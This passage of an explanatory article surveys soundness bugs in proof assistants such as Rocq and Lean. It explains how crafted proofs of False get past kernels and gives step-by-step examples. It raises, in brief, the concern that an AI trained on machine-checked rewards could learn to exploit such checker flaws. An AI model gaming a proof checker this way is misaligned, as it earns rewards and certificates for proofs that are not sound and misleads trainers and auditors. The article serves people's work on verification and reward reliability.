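# Soundness bugs in proof assistants and how far machine-checked rewards can be trusted

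## What does a proof checker check, and what counts as a soundness bug?

A proof assistant is a program that people or AI models use to write and check formal proofs. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) traces today's systems to research of the 1970s. The best known are Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Lean, Isabelle, Agda and the HOL provers, such as HOL4 and HOL Light. Mathematicians have used them for proofs too long to referee with confidence. Georges Gonthier announced a machine-checked proof of the Four-Colour Theorem in 2005, and the Flyspeck project finished one for the Kepler conjecture in 2014. Referees had spent five years on the original proof of the Kepler conjecture and were only "99% certain" of it. Engineers use the same tools on software such as seL4, an operating-system kernel with a complete proof that its code meets its specification.

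Two newer uses rely more heavily on the checker. AI developers train models with machine-checked rewards, training signals a model earns when a proof checker accepts its output. A developer or regulator might also want a checked proof as evidence that a system is safe. In both cases, often no person reads the proof, so much depends on what "accepted" means and how that verdict can be wrong.

### From the user's text to the kernel

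Take the theorem that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. In Lean a user could type:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The top line states the theorem. The lines under `by` are tactics, commands for building a proof: assume P ∧ Q, name that assumption `h`, and answer with its two halves in reverse order. This text then passes through Lean's front end, whose stages The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Macros rewrite convenient notation into plainer notation, and the elaborator runs the tactics and fills in whatever the user left unsaid. The output is a proof term, a complete written record of the proof that a separate program can check again:

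```
fun (P Q : Prop) (h : And P Q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

A proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" can be written as a small program that takes two propositions, P and Q, and a proof `h` of "P and Q", and returns a proof of "Q and P". Rocq, Lean and Agda are all based on this way of reading proofs, called the Curry–Howard correspondence. A proposition is a type, a proof of it is a program of that type, and checking the proof means checking the program's type.

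The kernel, the part of a proof assistant that alone decides whether a proof is accepted, starts work only now. It goes through the term piece by piece. Since `h` proves P ∧ Q, `h.right` proves Q and `h.left` proves P. `And.intro` combines these proofs, in that order, into a proof of Q ∧ P. The kernel then compares the type it has computed with the type the user stated. They match, so Lean adds `swap` to its environment, the store of everything defined and proved so far. If a bug in a tactic had left the two halves in their old order, the term would have proved P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q, and the kernel would have rejected it.

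Comparing types can require computation. To accept 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel has to do the addition and check that both sides are the same number. Some proofs need millions of such steps, so several systems have a second, faster evaluator.

This arrangement is meant to limit the amount of code that has to be right. According to the online guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a metaprogram (code that runs inside the proof assistant) can be as complicated as needed without adding to what users must trust, because it has to produce a proof in the kernel's own language. The guide limits this claim to proofs that the user exports and checks separately. Even then, users must trust the operating system and the hardware, and without the export they must also trust the parser and the elaborator. The trusted base is all the code, hardware and assumptions that must be right for an accepted proof to be right.

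The consistency of the logic itself is one of those assumptions. Checking proofs cannot remove it, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The best available substitute is a comparison with a theory that mathematicians already rely on. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites an earlier result that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent when one adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number. A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore imply a contradiction in this extended set theory too. The result does not show whether the C++ implementation of the rules is correct.

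### Why one proof of False is enough

False is the proposition that has no proof. In Rocq, Lean and Agda it is an inductive type, a type defined by listing the ways to build its members. The natural numbers have two ways, zero and successor, and False has none. To prove something about an arbitrary member of an inductive type, one gives an argument for each way it could have been built, so a proof about natural numbers has a case for zero and a case for successors. A proof that starts from a member of False has no cases, so it is complete whatever its conclusion. The corresponding rule in The Lean Language Reference's *Inductive Types* takes any proposition and a proof of False, and returns a proof of that proposition. The HOL provers define False as "every proposition holds", so a proof of False in their logic also proves any proposition.

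So one accepted proof of False would give one-line proofs of 0 = 1, of Fermat's Last Theorem and of its negation. Conversely, if a checker accepts a statement whose negation is provable, the two proofs together give a proof of False. People who look for soundness bugs, the defects that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement, therefore usually try to prove False directly.

A proof checked with a defective kernel can still be correct. Adams points out in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) that large proofs in systems with known flaws need not be wrong, because a flaw does harm only if the proof triggers it. How likely a proof is to trigger a flaw depends on who, or what, writes the proof.

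### Two designs, and Agda

Robin Milner's early proof program kept running out of memory because it stored every proof in full. He solved this in the Edinburgh LCF system by storing only the theorems. His group wrote the prover in a new programming language, ML, and defined a type called `thm`. Only a fixed set of functions, the logic's inference rules, could create values of this type. As Paulson and colleagues explain, ML's type checker guaranteed that anything of type `thm` had come from the rules, so the system didn't need to keep the proof.

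In a prover of this design, proving `swap` takes five calls to the kernel. They assume P ∧ Q, extract Q, extract P, join them as Q ∧ P, and discharge the assumption to get P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P. Each call returns a theorem, and only the last one needs to stay in memory. Isabelle and the HOL provers are LCF-style provers of this kind. Their users can write arbitrarily complex proof procedures in the language the kernel is written in, and those procedures can still produce theorems only through the kernel, provided the language's type system has no loopholes. The language and its compiler are therefore part of the trusted base.

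Rocq and Lean keep the proof term. That costs storage, but an independent checker, a second program that somebody has written separately, can go over the term later without running any of the user's code. (Adams counts Coq as LCF-style as well, in the broader sense that a single kernel guards all theorems.)

Agda fits neither description well. It produces terms, as Rocq and Lean do, but it has no small separate kernel. Cockx, one of Agda's developers, conceded on the Agda mailing list that it had "a much shakier foundation" than Rocq or Lean (*Small Kernel*, 2019). Agda's trusted core includes the termination check, the comparison of types, and the check that a definition by cases covers every case. Agda compares types with mostly the same code that it uses to solve constraints when filling in what the user omitted, whereas Rocq has a separate algorithm for each task. But Cockx also thought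 that many of Agda's features would have been much harder to add if it had had a core language from the start. A project named Agda Core is now building one. In June 2026 it still covered only part of Agda and lacked dependent pattern matching, among other things (de Vries, 2026, *Correct-by-Construction eta-conversion for Agda Core*).

The amount of trusted code differs widely between the systems. The figures below for HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq are Adams's counts for versions from about 2014. The Lean figure is Floris van Doorn's rough estimate from the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025). The figures are not directly comparable because the Isabelle figure includes parsing and printing.

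| System | What remains of a proof | Trusted code, in lines |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | the theorem's statement | about 900 |
| Isabelle | the theorem's statement | perhaps 18,000 |
| Rocq | a proof term | about 13,100 |
| Lean | a proof term | about 20,000 |
| Agda | a term, with no small kernel to recheck it | no clear boundary |

Van Doorn added that Lean's external checkers are only 6,000 to 8,000 lines long, so a large part of the kernel's code is not needed to implement the logic.

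### Three rules that keep False out

A kernel can be sound only if the rules it applies are sound. In the type theories behind Rocq, Lean and Agda, three of these rules directly affect whether False can be proved. The quickest way to understand each rule is to see what could be proved without it.

The strict positivity rule restricts which inductive types a user may define. It forbids a type under definition from appearing as the input of a function that its own members contain. Without this rule, a user could define a type Bad whose members can only be built by wrapping a function that turns any member of Bad into a proof of False. Let f be the function that takes a member of Bad, unwraps the function inside, and applies that function to the same member. The result is a proof of False, so f itself turns members of Bad into proofs of False and can be wrapped to make a member of Bad. Applying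 f to that member gives a proof of False that depends on no assumptions. The manual of F*, another language for writing proofs, gives this argument in *Inductive type definitions* with the strict positivity check switched off.

The termination check tests whether a recursive definition always ends. *Termination Checking in Agda-Core* (Jacques, 2026) shows why it is needed with a very short example, which declares `wrong` to be a proof of 0 = 1 and then defines it as `wrong`. The types match, but the proof refers only to itself. No algorithm can decide termination for every program, so each system applies a cautious criterion and rejects some harmless definitions. Rocq's guard condition requires one argument that gets structurally smaller at every recursive call. Agda uses the more permissive size-change principle, which follows arguments through chains of calls, so it accepts a function that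 shrinks its first argument in one call and its second in another. Lean's kernel has no such test. The elaborator has to translate every recursive definition into a few primitive forms of recursion that always end, and the kernel then checks the translation. A mistake in Lean's termination analysis should therefore produce a rejected term, while a mistake in Rocq's or Agda's can let a contradiction through.

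Universes are levels in a hierarchy of types that prevent a type from containing itself. Per Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory had no such levels, and its type V of all types contained itself. Martin-Löf had an argument that every computation in the theory terminates, which would have made the theory consistent, but Jean-Yves Girard showed the same year that it was inconsistent. *Polymorphism and the obstinate circularity of second order logic* (2017) recounts that Girard found a term of type "for every type x, a member of x", which amounts to a proof of everything. His construction adapts the Burali-Forti paradox of set theory. In that paradox, if all ordinals (the numbers that measure well-ordered sequences) formed a set, that set would have an ordinal of its own, larger than every ordinal.

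Girard's term is complicated, but *Stratified Type Theory* (2023) presents a shorter related argument that goes back to Thierry Coquand. A tree consists of a type X and a subtree for each member of X. A tree is well founded if all its subtrees are, so by induction every tree is well founded. Now suppose X is the type of all trees, and the subtree for each tree is that tree itself. The resulting tree has every tree as a subtree, including itself, so one can step from it to itself forever. It is therefore not well founded, which contradicts the induction. Universes prevent anyone from building this tree, because X has to come from level 0 and the type of all trees is at level 1.

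Rocq works out the levels for the user. It keeps a global graph of constraints between them and, according to its manual, stops with a "Universe inconsistency" error when a definition would create a cycle. *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* (2026) describes how the kernel's general rules block each of the four classical paradoxes in a Rocq library, including Burali-Forti's. This is good evidence that the rules are right, but weaker evidence that the code maintaining the graph is correct, since a bug there could let another paradox through while still blocking these four. Higher-order logic, which the HOL provers and Isabelle/HOL implement, has no type of types, which is partly why HOL Light can be so short.

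### Seven kinds of failure

Failures of a checker differ in cause, and the cause determines which precaution would have helped.

In an *inconsistent theory*, the rules permit a proof of False, so even a checker with no bugs would accept it. Martin-Löf's 1971 theory is the classic example. A modern system can also become inconsistent when a user combines optional features that are harmless on their own. Agda's documentation lists many options and combinations of options that could lead to inconsistency, and the `--safe` flag disables them. A false axiom added by a user is a different matter, because it is the user's own assumption. Lean records which axioms each proof depends on so that readers can object to them.

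A *kernel programming error* is a mistake in the code that implements sound rules. Adams's example is a subtle error in substituting an expression for a variable inside another expression, which is enough to make an inference rule unsound. Adams writes that virtually all theorem provers have had an unsound version at some point.

A *faulty evaluator used for speed* gives a wrong answer to a calculation, and the proof assistant relies on it. Lean, for example, lets a proof run compiled code in place of the kernel's slow evaluation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that somebody can construct an invalid proof whenever the two disagree. Lean marks proofs that use compiled code with an extra axiom, but independent checkers cannot recheck them without access to the compiler, which they don't have.

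Definitions should be abbreviations that add nothing to what one can prove. An *unsafe definition mechanism* accepts definitions that let users prove more. For example, if a user can define a constant c to mean "not c", even indirectly through several steps, they can prove False. Isabelle's treatment of overloaded constants has had this flaw.

A *report that hides assumptions* is a fault outside the kernel. Proof assistants let users postpone a proof with a placeholder, `sorry` in Lean, and treat the gap as an axiom. A command lists every axiom behind a theorem so that users can find these gaps. If the list omits one, an unfinished proof looks complete. An answer in the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* warns that Rocq's version of the command "can get confused in presence of modules" and recommends the separate checker coqchk instead.

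A *front-end or environment fault* adds a statement to the proved theorems without the kernel checking it. In a Zulip Chat Archive thread (2023), Kevin Buzzard showed Lean displaying a theorem whose statement was False and reporting that it depended on no axioms. A metaprogram had written directly to the environment. Another participant worried that a badly written tactic could do the same by accident. Running the stored theorems through the kernel exposes this kind of fault.

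All six are soundness bugs, because in each case the program as a whole reports something false as proved, and a trainer who gives a reward or an auditor who signs a certificate acts on that result. Limiting the term to defects in the kernel and its rules makes sense for someone repairing a kernel. The Lean manual's advice on how thoroughly to check proofs is similarly broad. It distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

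The remaining kind is a *true proof of the wrong statement*. Someone who wants to verify a sorting program might state only that its output is in order, and a program that always returns the empty list satisfies that. The front end can also introduce the error. Lean's elaborator is outside the trusted base for proofs, but as Henrik Böving pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), it may still mistranslate the statement that the user typed. The result can be as harmful as any contradiction, but it is not a soundness bug, because the formal statement does follow from the axioms. A perfect kernel and any number of independent checkers would accept the same proof, since their input doesn't include what the user meant to say.

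## What went wrong in Rocq, formerly Coq?

Rocq's developers keep a public list, *critical-bugs.md*, of the critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0. Entries usually give the component at fault, the affected versions, the finder, the fix and the developers' estimate of the risk. The copy distributed with version 8.20, the last major version under the name Coq, contains 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones. The table groups the fixed bugs under the developers' headings, except that "other" combines three small groups. The developers do not sort the unfixed bugs, so the table lists each one under the component named in its entry.

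| Component | Fixed | Unfixed | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing rules | 6 | 1 | a reference to the wrong variable |
| Modules | 5 | 2 | a comparison of two modules that skips a condition |
| Universes | 7 | 0 | a missing constraint between two levels |
| Primitive projections | 3 | 0 | a recursive call that the termination check overlooks |
| Evaluators | 19 | 2 | a wrong answer from a fast evaluator |
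| Library axioms | 6 | 0 | an axiom that contradicts a rule or a program |
| Other | 3 | 1 | a missing check on data read from a file |
| Total | 49 | 6 | |

(Primitive projections are a compact way to read a field of a record.)

Three of the six typing bugs come from forgetting to update de Bruijn indices, the numbers Rocq's kernel uses instead of names to refer to bound variables. Each index counts the bindings between the place where a variable occurs and the place that introduces it. When the kernel moves a term inside another binding, it has to raise some of the term's indices by one, or the term will refer to the wrong variable. Bruno Barras found a missing update of this kind in the termination check in 2008. It had probably been there since version 5.10, long before the list begins.

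The total of 49 is rough. It includes an evaluator bug that never reached a stable release, but leaves out further kernel bugs, described in the list's closing paragraph, that had not been investigated enough to call critical. The blog r6.ca preserves a one-line function, also by Barras, that turned a proof of True into a proof of False by calling itself. The list has no entry for this bug, though its closing paragraph mentions a repair to the termination check in version 8.1.

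The risk estimates need even more caution. Fourteen of the 49 fixed bugs have no estimate, or only a question mark. Most of the other estimates concern the risk of triggering a bug by accident, with phrases such as "unlikely to be activated by chance". This helps a mathematician with an honest proof, but it is of little use to someone who rewards an AI model for every accepted proof, because training can reinforce any trick that works, however unlikely a person would be to stumble on it.

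Five of the bugs show how differently a proof of False can arise.

| Bug | Affected versions | Found by | Fixed | Developers' risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytecode machine confuses constructors | 8.1 to 8.4pl5 (2007 to 2015) | Maxime Dénès, Pierre-Marie Pédrot | March and April 2015, by Benjamin Grégoire | none |
| Native compiler merges two names | 8.5 and 8.5pl1 | Pierre Letouzey, Dénès | May 2016, by Letouzey | none |
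| Template polymorphism loses universe constraints | at least 8.4 to 8.9.1; the cause dates from 2006 | Gaëtan Gilbert | August 2019, by Dénès and Matthieu Sozeau | moderate risk by chance |
| Module check ignores restrictions on inductive types | probably 7.4 to 8.15.0 | Pédrot | 8.15.1 | unlikely |
| Termination check contradicts propositional extensionality | from 6.1 | Daniel Schepler, Dénès, Arthur Azevedo de Amorim | October 2014, by Barras and Dénès | unlikely by chance, with a question mark |

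### Constructor number 256

Rocq has three evaluators for the computations required when the kernel compares types. The ordinary one works directly on terms. The bytecode machine, which users call with the command `vm_compute`, first compiles the term into instructions for a small interpreter written in C. The native compiler translates the term into OCaml, the language Rocq is written in, and compiles that to machine code. The kernel accepts the result from whichever evaluator the proof specifies.

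The bytecode machine kept the number of a constructor in a single byte. A byte can hold the numbers 0 to 255, so constructor number 256 came out as number 0. A proof of False needs only a type large enough to have a constructor with that number:

1. Define a type with 257 constructors, numbered 0 to 256, each of which holds a natural number.
2. Define a function `last` that returns `true` for a value built with constructor 256 and `false` for all others.
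3. Take the value v that constructor 256 builds from the number 0. The ordinary evaluator computes `last v` correctly, so the kernel accepts a proof that `last v = true`.
4. Ask the bytecode machine for the same computation. It reads constructor 256 as constructor 0, follows the wrong branch and returns `false`, so the kernel also accepts a proof that `last v = false`.
5. The two equations together give `true = false`.
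6. Define a function from these two values to propositions that sends `true` to True and `false` to False. Since `true = false`, the propositions True and False are equal as well. True has a proof, and so False has one.

In *A proof of false in Coq*, Guillaume Claret packaged this argument as an installable library called Falso that let users prove any proposition in one line. The argument uses no axioms, so Print Assumptions, the command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, returned an empty list for such proofs. Shape of Code's *Coq used to prove that false is true* predicted that the bug would be a standing joke for years.

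Types with 257 or more constructors exist in real programs, though few people write them by hand. In a 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Reid Barton mentioned one in the Haskell compiler GHC that has a constructor for each of about 700 basic operations. Someone verifying a compiler could have hit the bug by accident. In a later version of Coq, the bytecode compiler stops with an error if a type has more than about 16.8 million constructors. According to a comment in the source code, this limit is arbitrary but nobody needs more.

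### Two names that became one

Rocq allows Greek letters in names, but its native compiler had to produce names that OCaml accepts, so it replaced each Greek letter with a code based on its Unicode number. For example, `α` became `__U03b1_`. But `__U03b1_` is also a valid name in Rocq, and the compiler left it unchanged, so two different Rocq objects could have the same name in OCaml.

If one of the names stands for a true proposition and the other for a false one, the native evaluator reports that the two propositions are equal, because the compiled code does not distinguish them. The kernel then accepts a proof of the true proposition as a proof of the false one. The mistake is in a few lines that translate text, not in the logic or arithmetic. Those lines became part of the trusted base when the developers let the kernel rely on compiled code.

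### The other evaluator bugs

Fifteen of the 19 evaluator bugs affect only the bytecode machine, the native compiler or both, not the ordinary evaluator. Some were easy to trigger. From version 8.5 to 8.16.0, the native compiler compared the wrong parts when checking whether two function types were the same. Guillaume Melquiond found this bug, and the developers described its risk as "systematic". Another bug, in how the bytecode machine handled universes, was serious enough to lead the announcement of Coq 8.7.2 because it affected every release from 8.5 on.

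Three bugs introduced in version 8.13 had worse effects than wrong answers. Melquiond found that computations with floating-point numbers or arrays could corrupt the running program's memory and, in the worst case, make it execute arbitrary code. Anyone who can make a checker execute arbitrary code can change its verdict directly, without a proof of False.

The ordinary evaluator has also had errors. One of its optimisations relied on an assumption that failed for certain combinations of shared results. The bug predated version 7.0 and lasted until Barras fixed it in May 2008, so it was present when Gonthier announced the proof of the Four-Colour Theorem. Gonthier found the bug himself. The developers considered it "unrealistic" that anyone would exploit it by chance, which fits Adams's point about proofs that never trigger a flaw.

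### Missing constraints between universes

A list of types needs a higher universe level than a list of numbers, so no single level suits all lists. In May 2006 Hugo Herbelin added a feature called template polymorphism to deal with this. The kernel works out the level of each list type by replacing the level variable in the definition, say u, with the level of the elements.

A definition may be legal only if u meets some condition, such as being above another level v. The kernel keeps such conditions in its constraint graph, but it did not carry them over when it replaced u. A user could therefore apply the definition at a level below v, which the kernel should have rejected. With enough constraints missing, a user could build a type that in effect contains itself, then derive False through a version of Girard's paradox.

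Barras had already found a special case, in which two parameters of a definition shared one level, and Herbelin fixed it in October 2011. The general problem remained for almost eight more years. Gilbert noticed it by making definitions share levels explicitly. Pédrot then found a proof of False for versions 8.5 to 8.9, Sozeau found further variants, and Herbelin and Jason Gross adapted one to 8.4. The first fix, in version 8.10.0, was incomplete. Within months Gilbert found that using the same level in a parameter and in a constructor's argument created another constraint that the kernel missed.

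Four of the 49 bugs go back to Herbelin's change of 23 May 2006. The fourth is a wrong de Bruijn index, which Dénès found in 2014. In version 9.0 (March 2025), Pédrot replaced the rules for template polymorphism instead of patching them again. The Rocq Prover changelog describes template polymorphism as a special case of Rocq's general universe polymorphism. A universe level can now be template polymorphic only if it appears once among the parameters and nowhere in the types of the constructors.

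### Restrictions that got lost between modules

Unlike other types, a proposition in Rocq may contain something very large, such as an arbitrary type, and still count as small, at the bottom of the universe hierarchy. This is safe only because the kernel lets users open such a proposition while proving another proposition, but not take the contents out and use them as data. Rocq's developers call a type with this restriction "squashed". Without the restriction, someone could pack a large type into a small one and unpack it later, which would defeat the purpose of universes.

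The bug was in the module system. A module type describes what a module must provide, and the kernel checks each module against the module type it is declared to implement. For inductive types, the kernel did not check whether the type was squashed. A module could therefore supply a squashed type where the module type described an unrestricted one, and code written for the module type could then take out its contents.

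This bug went unnoticed from about version 7.4 until 8.15.0, plausibly because a default setting usually blocked it. Rocq normally generates induction theorems for each inductive type. A squashed type lacks the ones that produce data, so the comparison would usually fail on the missing theorem. To get the mismatch past the kernel, a user had to turn off the generation of these theorems in the module type. The developers rated the risk "unlikely" because the bug required that setting and because Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the result.

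Two of the six unfixed bugs also involve modules. Rocq lets users turn off universe checking, and Print Assumptions is supposed to report every theorem that depends on such an unsafe step. But applying a functor, a module that takes another module as input, can erase the record of that step. In August 2026, VulnCheck, a security company, described one form of this in which a module proves False with universe checking off, and Print Assumptions then reports no assumptions for the theorems built on it. The developers still listed the bug as unfixed at the time.

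### When "smaller" was not smaller

Rocq's termination check turned out to contradict propositional extensionality, the axiom that two propositions are equal whenever each implies the other. Many mathematicians find this axiom harmless, and Rocq's library of sets has assumed it since version 6.1.

Let T be an inductive proposition with one constructor, which wraps a function from False to T. Such a function exists because False has no cases to handle, so "False implies T" and T are both true. By propositional extensionality they are therefore equal, and this equality turns any proof of "False implies T" into a proof of T.

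The next step is to define a recursive function that takes a proof of T and returns a proof of False. It extracts the function inside that proof, uses the equality to convert it into a proof of T, and calls itself on the result. The termination check counted the extracted function as smaller because it is part of the original proof, and still counted it as smaller after the conversion. But the converted proof can be as large as the original, and the recursion never ends. The kernel accepted the definition anyway, and applying the recursive function to a proof of T gives a proof of False.

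In their entry, the developers describe this as an incompatibility "discovered late" rather than a programming error. The termination check was consistent with Rocq's other rules unless someone assumed the axiom. In October 2014, Barras and Dénès made the check stricter.

Rocq 9.1.0, released in September 2025, includes Yann Leray's fix for a termination check that had again made propositional extensionality inconsistent. Debian's copy of *bug_21053.v*, a regression test for the bug, assumes an equality between the type of natural numbers and itself that converts 0 into 1. A function f sends 0 to 0 and the successor of n to 1 + f(n′), where n′ is n after conversion. The old check would treat n′ as no larger than n and so accept f. But then f(1) = 1 + f(0′) = 1 + f(1), which is impossible because no natural number equals its own successor.

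### Functions passed as arguments

The best-known recent bug in Rocq needs no axiom. It entered the international catalogue of security flaws in August 2026 as CVE-2026-72705. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72705 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Rocq's termination check did not follow recursive calls that a function makes through its own arguments.

Rocq's termination check rejects a recursive function f that calls itself on a value that is not smaller than its argument. It also rejects f if f passes itself to an ordinary helper definition that makes the call, because the check unfolds the helper and finds the call. But if the helper was itself a recursive function, the check did not look for the call inside it, and Rocq accepted f.

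This gap allows a user to define a type equal to its own negation, so each member is also a function from members to proofs of False. The user can then prove False without assumptions through self-application, which the strict positivity rule is meant to prevent.

The proof uses no tactics, plugins or unsafe settings, and Print Assumptions lists no axioms for it. VulnCheck's advisory on the flaw credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard and lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected. It rates the severity as medium, 6.8 out of 10, with a high effect on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. That scale was designed for general software, but in a program whose only purpose is to tell proofs from non-proofs, a failure of integrity is about as bad as a flaw can be.

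Version 9.2.0, which contained the fix, came out in March 2026, about five months before the public notice. Installed copies can get the fix even later. The Linux distribution Fedora closed its ticket for the bug only in October 2026, when it shipped Rocq 9.3.0 (Vasilev, 2026, *CVE-2026-72705 rocq*).

Related flaws became public on the same day. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a check meant to identify which parameters stay the same throughout a recursion, but it looked only at functions that call themselves. It missed pairs of functions that call each other but never themselves, even if a parameter grew with each call. This bug appeared in version 8.20 and also disappeared in 9.2.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) traces a third flaw, still present in 9.2.0, to size information that becomes wrong when a function converts its argument along an equality between types. This is the third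 time in twelve years that such a conversion has caused an error in the termination check. A fourth, OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, leaves universe checking in the wrong state after a module closes.

The termination check accounts for only five of the 49 fixed bugs in the list that came with version 8.20, but for seven of the nine since then. Version 9.1.0 repaired five of those nine, four in the termination check and one in the module system. The other four are the flaws of August 2026. The shift may partly reflect where people have been looking, especially in 2026, when a search with Anthropic's AI model Claude turned up seven bugs. But the check is also difficult code, because it has to recognise as many harmless recursions as possible, and each change that lets it accept more of them could also let it accept a bad one.

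### What coqchk can catch

Rocq comes with a separate program, `coqchk`, now also available as `rocq check`, which rechecks the definitions and proofs in compiled files. It contains no tactics, bytecode machine or native compiler, so it uses the ordinary evaluator to recheck proofs that relied on `vm_compute`. The contradiction from constructor 256 would therefore fail at step 4.

Coqchk and the kernel apply the same rules for types, universes and termination, and they share much of their code. In earlier versions, the developers had to correct the two programs separately, as they did for a universe bug around version 8.9. By June 2026, one mistake could affect both. Jason Gross (2026), in *Fix de Bruijn index bug in inductive_of_mutfix.find_ind*, reported a wrong index that made the kernel and `rocq check` fail on the same recursive definitions. That bug caused false rejections, which do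 not threaten soundness, but it shows that coqchk is not an independent checker, since nobody wrote its termination check separately.

The developers' list includes coqchk's exposure to many of the bugs, which allows a rough count for the 49 fixed ones:

| Was coqchk affected? | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| No | 23 |
| Yes | 9 |
| Unknown, unclear or not stated | 17 |

Sixteen of the 23 are evaluator bugs, and one of those is doubtful. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, multiplying large numbers on 32-bit computers gave wrong results. A user who reproduced the bug in the forum thread *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine* multiplied 2³² by 2³¹ and got twice the right answer from all three evaluators. The list still counts coqchk as safe because coqchk has no bytecode machine, but the ordinary evaluator also gave the wrong answer.

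Of the five bugs in the second table above, coqchk was unaffected by the two in the fast evaluators and caught the one in the module check. It accepted the proof of False from template polymorphism when the developers tried it in versions 8.4 and 8.9. The list has a question mark for propositional extensionality, but a program that applied the same termination rule would presumably have accepted the same proof. The same reasoning applies to CVE-2026-72705. Of the six unfixed bugs, coqchk avoids the two in the evaluators and rejects files that exploit the two in Print Assumptions. It shares the fifth, which is in the handling of names, and the sixth is a gap in coqchk alone.

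Coqchk exposed at least one bug in ordinary work, when Enrico Tassi ran it on Mathematical Components, a large library of formal algebra, and found that Coq was losing universe constraints between files. When Coq compared a module with its module type, it worked out which universe levels had to lie below which others. It enforced these constraints for the rest of the session but did not save them in the compiled file. Other files then loaded the module without them, so two files could each look consistent but together violate the universe hierarchy. The bug affected versions 8.2 to 8.4 until Tassi fixed it in March 2014. It is one of the few bugs that the developers thought somebody "could" exploit "by mistake".

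Using a second program to check proofs also adds code that can fail. From version 8.10, coqchk omitted a test on certain marks that indicate whether the kernel may ignore a value when comparing terms. The omission had no effect until version 8.19.0 introduced a bug that produced wrong marks, which coqchk then accepted. Mario Carneiro found a more direct danger in versions 8.10 to 8.18.1, where reading a specially made compiled file could crash coqchk or make it execute arbitrary code. Files that Coq had produced were safe, but anyone who ran coqchk as a precaution on a compiled file from a stranger was at risk.

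## What went wrong in Lean before the summer of 2026, and in its compiler?

Lean's designers knew about the recurring bugs in Coq and wanted a simpler kernel that would avoid them. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 is an almost complete rewrite, but its developers kept the kernel and extended it, mostly for speed, and these extensions introduced soundness bugs.

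### What the kernel adds to the theory

In the bare type theory, the number 1,000 is the successor function applied to zero a thousand times, and addition has to process those successors one at a time. Lean 4's kernel stores numbers in binary and computes with ordinary machine code, including GMP, a C library for very large integers. In January 2021, seven operations worked this way. A later version of Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* counts 15, including division, remainders and operations on bits. Similarly, a string is a list of characters in the logic, but Lean stores it as bytes.

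Each built-in operation therefore has two definitions, one in Lean's library that people reason with and one in machine code that the kernel computes with. If the two disagree on a single input, a user can prove two contradictory equations. The official kernel recognises the operations only by name and never compares the definitions. Someone could exploit this by replacing Lean's basic library with one that defines addition differently, though the developers do not support such a setup. Lean4Lean, a stricter checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, confirms when it meets the definition of addition that a + 0 = a and that a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1. By induction, these two equations fix the result for all numbers.

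In 2026 the developers also limited each number the kernel handles to 128 MB by default. According to The Lean Language Reference, one purpose of the limit is to keep the arithmetic within a range where the underlying library has had plenty of use.

Lean 4's kernel also handles nested inductive types itself, such as a type of trees in which every tree is built from a list of smaller trees. Lean 3 translated such definitions into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, worked out Lean 4's procedure from the source code. The kernel makes a private copy of the list type for lists of trees, checks the trees and the copy together, and generates their induction rules. It then puts the original list type back wherever the copy appears. The kernel therefore stores something not quite the same as what it checked, and a mistake in copying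 or restoring can let an unchecked term through. A gap in the handling of nested types led to a proof of False, which prompted the emergency release described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*.

The kernel also caches which terms it has found equal. Once it has confirmed a = b and b = c, it can accept a = c without comparing a and c directly. But for some terms, direct comparison confirms the first two equations and rejects the third. Whether the kernel accepts a = c can then depend on what it compared earlier, so a definition may pass one check with one answer and the next check with the opposite answer. A bug of this kind became known in August 2026.

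These additions also weaken the argument for Lean's consistency. The proof that relates Lean's theory to set theory came before Lean added nested types and a new rule about when two records are equal. Carneiro writes that the proof no longer applies directly, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

### Three wrong answers in arithmetic

Himmel (2021) posted, in *Contradiction?* on 31 January 2021, a one-line proof of False for a development build of Lean 4. Lean's library defines the remainder of n divided by 0 as n, so 1 mod 0 = 1 is a theorem. The C code behind the kernel's shortcut for computing remainders returned 0 instead, so the kernel also accepted 1 mod 0 = 0, and the two equations together give 1 = 0. Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms. Carneiro found the faulty line within seven minutes, and Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, pushed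 a fix within eleven hours of the post. De Moura confirmed that the machine code for these operations is part of Lean's trusted base.

The official kernel's arithmetic failed again in 2022, when the kernel accepted another false result. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, rejects the proof, presumably because it uses different arithmetic code.

Bhavik Mehta gave a third case in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, a discussion started by Rute (2025). He showed a function that returns the degree of the polynomial Xⁿ, which is 0 when n is 0. But the kernel, evaluating the function itself without the compiler, accepted that the square of this value was not 0. It had apparently failed to reduce the value to a plain number, then calculated with it as if it were one. Mehta pointed to a change in Lean that fixed the problem.

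### A variable lost to an overflow

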